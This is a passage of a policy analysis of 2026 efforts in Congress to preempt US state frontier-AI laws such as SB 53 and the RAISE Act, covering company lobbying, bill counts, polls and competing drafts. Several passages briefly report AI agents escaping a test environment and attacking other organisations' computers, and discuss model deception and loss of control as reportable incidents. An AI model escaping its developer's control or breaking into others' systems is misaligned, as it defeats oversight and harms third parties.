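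The argument about outlier states is more political. Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, accuse legislators in California, Colorado, Illinois and New York of trying to "impose their will on the rest of the country". Two Republican members of Congress, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, made the same complaint about their own states when they asked the Commerce Department in February 2026 to include Colorado's AI Act and the RAISE Act in its list of state laws. They argued that the RAISE Act would make New York a "de facto national regulator", according to S&P Global's *Companies face compliance limbo as Trump administration targets state AI laws* (2026). The democratic objection is serious, since a voter in Ohio cannot remove a legislator in Albany. The White House made the case more crudely by citing "woke" state laws, including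 the RAISE Act, as Hayden (2026) reports in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, although that act does not regulate what models say.

On national security, Lehane argued that states should not be making decisions "on behalf of the whole country" or conducting highly technical reviews. Federal testers can use classified information, which matters when judging whether a model gives real help with a nuclear weapon. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international frontier rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. This is a strong argument against letting a state decide whether a model is safe. It has less force against SB 53, under which developers make that judgment themselves and disclose how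 they made it. It has more force against New York, whose new research center at Binghamton will evaluate models.

### The argument for leaving the states alone

Opponents of preemption point out first that Congress has not passed a replacement for the state laws. James Steyer, the founder of Common Sense Media, said in 2025 that the moratorium would leave families "to fend for themselves against the most powerful technology of our time" (Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*). By early December 2026 there was still no federal statute on frontier safety, and an executive order in June had created only a voluntary system for giving the government early access to models.

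The federal government has some coercive power over developers. CSIS notes that the government used export controls on 12 June to block non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. But export controls determine who may use a model; they don't require a developer to publish a safety plan or report that a model has escaped. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, no American authority could enforce general duties of this kind on frontier developers. The European Union's AI Act would still require assessments and incident reports from companies that sell in the EU, and it covers more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law.

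Anthropic's handling of Mythos shows how much currently depends on developers' goodwill. In April 2026 it decided to release the model only to vetted organisations because the model was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. CSIS observes that no authority could have compelled that decision. SB 53 could not have done so either, except by holding Anthropic to its own published framework. The episode is therefore an argument for stronger law as well as for keeping SB 53.

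States can also try out rules and drop the ones that don't work. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report behind SB 53, argued that states can "pioneer novel policies while working toward harmonization". CSIS thinks this has largely happened. None of the later bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan revived SB 1047's shutdown requirement.

The R Street Institute reads the states' record differently. In 2025 California passed a law requiring large online platforms to label AI-generated content. Governor Newsom feared for users' privacy and asked legislators to fix the law before it took effect. By then the idea had spread to New York, Florida and Virginia, according to the institute's *AI Policy Contagion*. California noticed its mistake, which is how experimentation is supposed to work, but other states had copied the policy before anyone knew whether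 it was a good one.

Some opponents of preemption would welcome a strong federal law if it let states go further. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, complained that a House draft published in June replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the same draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful overall.

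### Members who break with their parties

Neither party is united on this. Republican opponents of Trump's approach include Governors DeSantis, Cox and Sanders, Senator Hawley, and Doug Fiefia, the sponsor of Utah's frontier bill. Most of them have defended child safety laws or states' rights in general, so they might accept a narrower measure.

Senator Blackburn's objection to the moratorium never extended to protecting SB 53. In March 2026, eight months after defeating the moratorium, she released a draft bill that would preempt state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, according to the National Law Review.

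Among Democrats, Governor Polis of Colorado supported the 2025 moratorium, and Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts wrote the June draft with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had earlier avoided taking a position on preemption, saying it "hasn't been brought to the leadership level yet" (Demand Progress' *As Democratic Leader Jeffries Keeps Quiet*).

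### How the companies' positions changed

OpenAI has wanted relief from state frontier rules throughout, but it now offers much more in return. In March 2025 it proposed exempting companies from state rules on frontier security if they voluntarily let the federal government review their models. Lehane said part of the incentive should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff", Insurance Journal reported. That August, in a letter quoted by PYMNTS, he asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's requirements if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

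By June 2026 OpenAI was asking for binding rules. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed a federal law based on SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The law would require yearly independent audits and protect whistleblowers. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could not block their release. Congress would then preempt state laws on the same risks. OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism", meaning that states develop a common rule and Congress adopts it. Until then, Lehane wants more states to pass nearly identical laws.

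In August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. Such conduct would be covered even if no one died or was injured, so the change would close part of the gap the attack exposed.

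Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, is sceptical of OpenAI's motives. OpenAI's president helps fund the super PAC Leading the Future, and Stan concludes that the company's positions share a concern with "who holds the pen". This fairly describes the company's motive, but the substance of its position has changed since March 2025, as its proposed federal law would impose heavier duties than SB 53 does.

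Google initially took a similar position. Its 2025 submission to the White House asked for federal policy that would "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development", TechTarget reported. In July 2026 it proposed a Frontier AI Regulatory Organization, an industry-based body supervised by a federal agency. Google's president of global affairs said on the *Scaling Laws* podcast that the model is FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers (Frazier and Walker, 2026). Existing laws would govern less capable systems.

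Anthropic has moved toward stricter conditions for preemption. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the proposed ten-year ban "too blunt" in June 2025 and asked for a federal transparency standard instead (Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* (2025)). A year later, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) said Congress should not preempt state law unless it enacts a regime at least as strong as the one Anthropic proposes. Even then, the framework said, federal law should displace only the safety functions it takes over, and developers that obey it should still be open to lawsuits under other state laws. Few members of Congress have proposed anything that strict, so for now Anthropic's position amounts to opposing preemption.

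Meta's policy position is less clear. CSIS lists Meta among the companies that gave regulators their views on state and international frameworks, but Meta does not appear to have published a detailed national plan like those of the other three companies. In 2025 it set up super PACs to support state candidates who favor lighter AI rules.

### A thousand bills and three frontier laws

Supporters of preemption often cite more than 1,000 state AI bills, which is an accurate count of proposals, not laws. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* found that legislators introduced 1,208 bills in 2025, up from 634 the year before, and that 144 became law. S&P Global gives MultiState's total as 145. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that New York University's Center on Technology Policy counted 159, plus 37 laws on data centers. The totals vary because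 each tracker decides what counts as an AI law.

Most of these laws impose no duties on AI companies. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025* (2025) found that about 9% of the bills it tracked became law, and that most of the ones that passed dealt with government use of AI or state investment. Only 26 of the laws MultiState had counted by November 2025 placed duties on private developers or users of AI.

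| What the 2025 figure counts | Number | Share of bills introduced |
|---|---|---|
| AI bills introduced | 1,208 | 100% |
| AI laws enacted | 144 or 145 | 12% |
| Laws with duties for private developers or users, by November | 26 | 2% |
| Laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models | 2 | 0.2% |

The two frontier laws of 2025 were SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Illinois added a third in July 2026, and Connecticut protected whistleblowers at frontier developers without adopting those laws' other duties.

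Brennen reports that states enacted 109 AI laws in the first half of 2026, compared with 121 in the same period of 2025. Such counts understate the burden in one way, because companies also have to watch bills that might pass. Fourteen of the 2026 laws regulated companion chatbots or similar products. They share some basic warnings but differ over how to check users' ages and how much control parents should have. The R Street Institute argues that there are several patchworks on different subjects, rather than one. That seems right, so conflict among chatbot laws is little evidence of conflict among frontier laws.

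### Following the strictest state

The frontier laws look alike because New York and Illinois copied much of California's. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) describes all three as apparently coordinated.

Some of the remaining differences are in how strict the states make the same duty. Illinois, like California, allows 15 days for an ordinary incident report, so a developer that meets New York's 72-hour deadline everywhere satisfies all three states' deadlines. But the early report will contain less information than one written two weeks later, and the developer may have to send each state an update.

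Other differences are tasks that one state adds, such as Illinois's audit, New York's disclosure statement and fees, or California's anonymous reporting channel. A developer has to do all of these, which adds to its costs, but none appears to stop it from obeying another state's law. The laws do not conflict in the way the Illinois and Arkansas mudflap rules did.

New York's power to adopt further rules by regulation is a bigger worry for developers, because they cannot prepare for requirements that nobody has written yet. New York could also use this power to depart from California's text without another legislative vote.

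A pending Michigan bill would cause more trouble than any law passed so far. According to CSIS, it would cover models that cost more than $5 million in compute if the developer had spent over $100 million on such models in the previous 12 months. This test does not use the 10^26 threshold and would include much smaller models. A developer could follow the strictest rule by treating all these models as frontier models everywhere, but it would have to write reports on many models that three states deliberately left out. CSIS expects the bill may come to resemble the others as it advances, as New York's did. Massachusetts is considering a bill close to California's.

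This similarity weakens the argument about a patchwork but strengthens the one about outlier states. If New York and Illinois keep copying California, developers face something close to a single national rule, written mostly by legislators in Sacramento. The democratic objection to one state setting rules for the whole country is a stronger argument for preemption than the complaint about fifty conflicting regimes for frontier models. The best reply is that Congress can replace California's rule whenever it can agree on a better one.

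### What compliance might cost, and for whom

Large companies seem to avoid much of the cost of varying state laws. Bryan McGowan, who leads AI governance at the consulting firm KPMG, told S&P Global that most large companies build one program around international standards instead of adapting to each state. KPMG has barely changed its own framework since 2023, despite thousands of proposed regulatory changes. McGowan sells this kind of advice and was speaking about AI rules in general, but his account suggests that complying with a second or third similar law costs much less than complying with the first.

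As a rough estimate, suppose a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the level above which SB 53's heavier duties apply, hired ten people at $400,000 a year each to work only on complying with state frontier laws. They would cost $4 million a year, or 0.8% of its revenue. An Illinois audit and New York's fees would add to that, but a developer the size of OpenAI or Google would pay a far smaller share of its revenue.

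Very few companies are in that position. CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, Epoch AI's public estimates put only three models above 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. The true number may well be higher, since developers rarely publish these figures, but companies that train models this large are unlikely to be struggling start-ups. The argument that many regimes hurt small firms most is therefore a good reason to look at chatbot and hiring laws, but not to preempt SB 53.

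### What polls asked

Polls on preemption give very different results depending on the question. TechNet (2025), which represents technology companies, asked roughly 2,000 people to choose between "a single national development policy" and "50 individual states mandating their own development policies", "even if neither is exactly right". Respondents chose the national policy by 71% to 29%. The question had no option for people who were unsure, and "mandating" appeared only in the description of the states.

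The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a university survey, found a smaller margin in favor of federal leadership. It asked 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 whether "the federal government" or "state governments" should "take the lead on regulating artificial intelligence". The federal government got 52%, the states 15%, and 33% were not sure. Among Democrats, 57% preferred federal leadership, compared with 47% of Republicans. Overall, 65% of respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% said it had done too much.

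Support drops when polls ask about blocking state laws. A YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group, found 57% against adding preemption to the 2025 defence bill and 19% in favor (*New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations*). Demand Progress, a left-leaning group that opposes preemption, found that 70% of Democratic voters and 79% of independents wanted Democratic leaders in Congress to oppose a preemption bill. Both sponsors had taken a side on preemption, as TechNet had, and some respondents to the YouGov poll may have disliked the use of a defence bill more than preemption itself.

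These answers are compatible, because someone can want Washington to take the lead on AI and still object to stopping states from acting before Congress has set its own rules. Neither TechNet nor Annenberg asked whether states should be able to go further than a national law, which is the choice between a federal floor and a federal ceiling.

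## Preemption bills in Congress, March to December 2026

In 2025 Congress twice considered blocking state AI laws without agreeing on a replacement. The main proposals of 2026 would have both blocked state laws and put federal duties on frontier developers, and those duties grew heavier over the year. Congress had enacted none of these proposals by early December.

### The White House framework and the first Senate bills

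In March the White House sent Congress its legislative recommendations, the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) describes this as a change of strategy. Most of the agencies named in the December 2025 order had missed their deadlines, so the administration turned to Congress, the only branch that can preempt state law broadly.

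In its framework, the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, states would keep their zoning powers, control over their own use of AI, and their general laws, including those that protect children and consumers. But they could not regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with implications for foreign policy and national security.

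California could argue that publishing a safety plan is not an undue burden, but the rule about development applies no matter how small the burden is. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover companies because they train very large models, so a statute that followed the framework closely would override most of both laws.

Senator Blackburn released a draft the same month, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. She wanted to end the patchwork of state laws, and she included strict safeguards for children. Accounts of her preemption clause differ. Jung writes that it would override state laws that conflict with the bill, so California could keep any duty that developers could meet while also complying with the federal ones. The National Law Review described a clause covering state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, which would override nearly all of SB 53 except, perhaps, its protections for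 employees. Both accounts may be right, since a bill can contain both kinds of clause.

Senators Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell proposed the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would establish CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, in statute and have it help other agencies develop voluntary best practices. Jung thinks this would let federal agencies occupy the whole field of AI regulation and implicitly preempt state laws. That seems doubtful, because courts are wary of field preemption and voluntary advice leaves states plenty of room to regulate. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would probably survive this bill intact.

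### The Great American AI Act

Representative Jay Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. Bullock reports that Lori Trahan agreed, citing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was announced in April. On 4 June they published a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, with the support of two more members from each party. In an article quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), they argued that policy for such a transformative technology lasts only "if it's written by both parties".

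The draft used the same compute threshold as the state laws, 10^26 operations, and Bullock notes that it copied some of SB 53 almost word for word. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish and follow a safety framework. Smaller frontier developers would have had to publish transparency reports and report incidents only if their revenue exceeded $50 million, a minimum the state laws don't have. Incident reports would have been due within 15 days, as in California, rather than within 72 hours, as in New York.

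Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft differed from the state laws on which incidents developers would have had to report. The draft did not require an incident to cause death, injury or property damage, but it left out deception by a model, which both state laws include.

The largest addition was a system of private auditors, or independent verification organisations. CAISI would have licensed them, and every large developer would have had to hire one. The auditor would have checked whether the developer kept its promises and whether its precautions were good enough. Neither California's nor New York's law requires anyone to make that second judgement. CAISI's budget would have grown from $15 million to $100 million a year so that it could oversee the auditors, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

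Bullock considered federal licensing of auditors far better than any scheme a state could run. When developers choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors have a reason to compete by being lenient. A federal agency could set rules on conflicts of interest and revoke the licences of auditors who broke them. He also supported the proposal to let the Commerce Department set a minimum quality for safety frameworks, because xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory one.

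But the draft did not make clear what would happen if an auditor found a developer's precautions inadequate. CAISI could penalise a company for refusing to hire an auditor or hand over records, though perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's advice. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* noted that the system relied on private audits after training and gave no federal agency the power to veto a release.

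### Three years without state rules on development

In exchange, no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The ban would have lasted three years from enactment. Development meant what a developer does before deployment, such as training a model and deciding whether it is safe enough to release.

Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and "preempt" other laws, such as California's AB 2013 on training data. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the draft's text made no such distinction. Federalizing SB 53 might change little for a developer, which would go on publishing similar documents, but California's legislators could no longer tighten the rules.

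Some parts of the state laws might have survived. The draft spared laws on activities after deployment, so California could have argued that it could still demand incident reports about models already on sale. SB 53's ban on retaliation might also have survived, because it is an employment rule. The draft's own whistleblower section protected only people who reported a violation of federal law, so a safety researcher who warned the state about a lawful but dangerous project would have needed SB 53's protection.

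The clause also extended well beyond frontier laws. Bullock expected judges to look at what a state law makes developers do in practice, whatever its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court set aside a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs because it worked as "a command to slaughterhouses", which federal law did not let states regulate. By the same logic, a chatbot law that companies could satisfy only by retraining their models might count as a law on development. Bullock thought the clause would almost certainly override a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. It might also override several states' child-safety laws on chatbots.

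That breadth threatened the groups that had defeated the moratorium in 2025, and the draft offered no child protections in return. A spokesperson said Obernolte wanted to handle child protection in a separate bill, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state. House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", Jung reports. Industry and labor groups also objected, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

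Bullock suggested that the draft override only those state duties for which it provided a federal equivalent. He thought most of the AI safety community would then support it or stay neutral.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan largely took up that idea. On 23 July they and the same four colleagues introduced a narrower bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which dropped the sections on subjects such as education and layoffs. As introduced, the bill keeps the 10^26 trigger and sorts developers into three tiers. Companies in the higher tiers must also perform all the duties of the tiers below.

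| Developer | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | Over the past three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Published safety framework, yearly compliance audit, registration, quarterly summaries of risks from internal use |
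| Very large frontier | Over the past three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation, with a report at least every six months |

The federal bill's spending test covers different companies from the states' revenue test. A laboratory that spent $2 billion in three years and had $60 million in revenue would face the heavier duties under the bill but not under SB 53. A bank with $20 billion in revenue that spent $300 million on a single frontier model would face them in California and New York but not under the bill.

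A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules and license the verification organisations, which would judge whether a developer's precautions are "acceptable". Under the bill, precautions are acceptable if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Neither state law has such a standard, but the bill's is loose, since a developer that expects very large benefits from a model could justify a good deal of risk.

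The bill also defines incidents more broadly. Developers would have to report any loss of control over a frontier model and any theft of its weights, even if nobody was hurt. The bill also restores deception to the list of incidents. If a frontier model escaped its developer's control and broke into a hospital's network without injuring anyone, the developer would have to tell the federal government within 72 hours, though neither California nor New York would require a report.

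Fines could reach $1 million for each day a violation continues. A developer that published its framework 30 days late could be fined up to $30 million, compared with up to $1 million in California if a court treated the delay as one violation.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or release of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed if the Secretary made a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing and challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

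No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This limit seems aimed at actions like the one in June, when the administration used export controls against Anthropic's models with no procedure designed for the purpose. The Commerce Department could still cite some other ground for an export control.

### What the July bill would leave to the states

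The FRONTIER Act bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and incident reports. The ban has no expiry date. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) identifies SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the ban's intended targets.

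Those three areas cover the frameworks, transparency reports, quarterly summaries and incident reports that both states require. They also cover New York's disclosure statement, because the clause extends to registration. California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not "new". The text gives that argument some support, but "new" could equally mean additional to the federal duties. The bill also bars states from enforcing such laws, not just from adopting them.

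SB 53's ban on retaliation would probably survive this clause too, and it would matter more than before because the July bill has no whistleblower section.

In place of their old role, state attorneys general could opt in to receive developers' confidential reports and sue for the federal fines. California's attorney general could therefore seek far more money than SB 53 allows from a developer that broke its own framework. But if the US Attorney General sued over the same violation, the state's case would have to stop until the federal one ended. A federal official who wanted to protect a company could sue it and then settle cheaply.

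States could also still pass laws on subjects outside the three areas. For example, the clause would not expressly stop California from requiring developers to be able to shut down every copy of a dangerous model they control, as SB 1047 would have done, because that is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. The FRONTIER Act would stop a state from making a developer describe its precautions, but would not expressly stop the state from dictating them. A developer would cite *Geier* to argue that such a law obstructs the balance Congress had struck. Laws that protect minors or apply to every kind of business would also remain in force, including those on which California's suit against OpenAI is based.

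The bill could leave a gap in regulation because its ban on state laws would take effect on enactment, while several federal duties would start later. If Trump had signed it on 1 February 2027, California and New York could have stopped enforcing their laws that day. The Commerce Department would have had until 31 July to set up a system for receiving incident reports, and developers would have had until February 2028 to publish a federal framework. In the meantime, no specific law would have required a large developer to follow its safety framework, though a company that publicly promised to follow one could still face a claim of deception.

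The more serious problem is that the July bill would let the new under secretary raise the trigger of 10^26 operations, but only Congress could lower it. Anthropic disclosed in December that most of its 2026 Claude models fall below that level, which suggests that the threshold will need to come down.

California might not be able to fill the gap. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a frontier model, so the state could argue that it can still require safety frameworks for smaller models. But the clause on incident reports covers any "AI model". If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations escaped its developer's control, federal law would not require a report, and a state law that specifically required AI developers to file one would be preempted.

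Even so, the narrower clause won over some critics. Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft because it would have stopped states from passing even light transparency rules, but it endorsed the July bill, according to a statement on Capitol Releases. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, called the bill "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in another statement on Capitol Releases, while asking for further changes. One of the bill's sponsors, the Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, called it "not perfect" but wanted something that could "actually pass this Congress".

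### Escaped agents and the Senate talks

The week the FRONTIER Act appeared, the public learned that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who sponsored the bill, cited the escape to argue for it, saying such an incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

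Attitudes in Washington had begun to change before that. In early June, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of placing strict requirements on companies. Yet Trump had just signed an order for voluntary tests of frontier models' hacking abilities, led by the National Security Agency. Bullock writes that, because of Mythos, senior officials were even considering a licensing system like the one for new drugs. In the summer's escapes, unreleased models actually attacked other organisations' computers, which had not happened with Mythos. A rule that applies only once a model is released would have come too late to prevent those attacks.

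By September, Senators John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar (a Minnesota Democrat) were discussing a much stronger bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report based on accounts from two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. The bill would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

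The senators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any agreement must require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Before the August recess, Cruz had cancelled a committee session on AI legislation to concentrate on child safety. He said in September that the committee might hold one.

This was a considerable change for Cruz. His 2025 moratorium had placed no duties on developers, but he was now negotiating over a federal power to stop a product from reaching the market, a power that no state claims.

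Nobody published a text, so it is impossible to say which parts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act the senators would have left in force. The reported terms include no duty to publish a safety framework. If Congress adopted those terms and overrode both state laws in full, developers would have to take more care, but the public might learn less about what they were doing.

The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending. On 16 September, Trahan and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led members of both parties in urging House leaders to act immediately, according to Trahan's office (*Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

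### The elections and the November proposals

After the November elections, Democrats are due to control Congress from January 2027. On 19 November Trahan proposed revising the FRONTIER Act to make the federal rule a minimum standard, so that states could keep stronger laws. The outline of another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, takes the same approach.

The elections probably explain much of this. In July Trahan needed Republican leaders to bring her bill to a vote, and she could offer them preemption in return. From January she will need Democratic leaders instead, and many House Democrats rejected her June draft because of its preemption clause.

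A federal floor would affect the two state laws more than any rewording of the three areas could. If the revision keeps July's federal duties, some state provisions will matter less. For example, a developer that reports every incident to the federal government within 72 hours will have a report ready well before California's 15-day deadline. But under a floor, California could lower its compute trigger to 10^25 without waiting for Congress, New York could keep its power to write further rules, and both states could keep enforcing their own laws in the months before the federal duties begin.

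Developers would lose the single national rule they wanted in exchange. They might also argue in court about which law is stronger. New York allows fines of up to $3 million for a repeat violation, while the July bill allows $1 million a day, so New York's limit is higher for a violation that ends within two days but lower for one that lasts a week.

| Proposal | Trigger and main federal duties | State laws displaced | What would remain of SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
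|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework, March | Recommendations only | Those that regulate AI development or impose undue burdens | Little, if Congress followed it closely |
| Blackburn's draft, March | Frontier developers; also strict safeguards for children | Those on managing catastrophic risk, or those that conflict with the bill | Perhaps only employee protections |
| Great American AI Act, 4 June | 10^26 operations; frameworks, incident reports, licensed auditors | Those specifically regulating AI development, for three years | Perhaps employee protections and reports on released models |
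| FRONTIER Act, 23 July | 10^26 operations, with spending tiers; audits and emergency orders | Those on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date | Employee protections; attorneys general could enforce the federal duties |
| Senate talks, September | The most advanced models; duty of care and a power to block releases | State AI laws, with no published wording | Unknown |
| Trahan's revision, 19 November, and the SAFE AI Act outline | A revised FRONTIER Act; a separate outline | Stronger state laws would stay | Any duty stricter than the federal one |

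### Sixty votes and a signature

Republicans control both chambers until the new Congress meets in January and could still bring a preemption bill to the floor. In the Senate, as in 2025, they need at least seven Democrats to reach 60 votes. Klobuchar's part in the talks shows that some Democrats will discuss overriding state laws in return for strong federal duties. But a Democrat who dislikes the terms has good reason to wait a few weeks and negotiate from the majority. Any bill that has not passed by January lapses, and its sponsors must introduce it again in the new Congress.

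The most obvious place to add preemption is the annual defence bill, which Congress usually finishes in December. As in 2025, the bill could lose votes if it includes a clause on state AI laws, but this time supporters could offer more in return by adding the FRONTIER Act's duties to the clause.

From January, Democratic leaders can refuse to schedule a bill that overrides state laws, so preemption will need their consent as well as 60 Senate votes. Democrats will also find it hard to pass a federal floor, because their Senate majority will fall short of 60, so they will need Republican votes, and President Trump can veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes.

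Trump would have little reason to sign a bill that put new duties on developers but left SB 53 in force, because he wants a single national standard. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would suit him better because it displaces the state laws he objects to, although it also places strict duties on companies and limits his power to restrict their models. The most likely deal is some form of the exchange that Obernolte and Trahan tried in July. Democrats could insist on keeping the state laws without conceding anything, but to make a deal they would have to decide how much federal regulation would make it worth giving those laws up.
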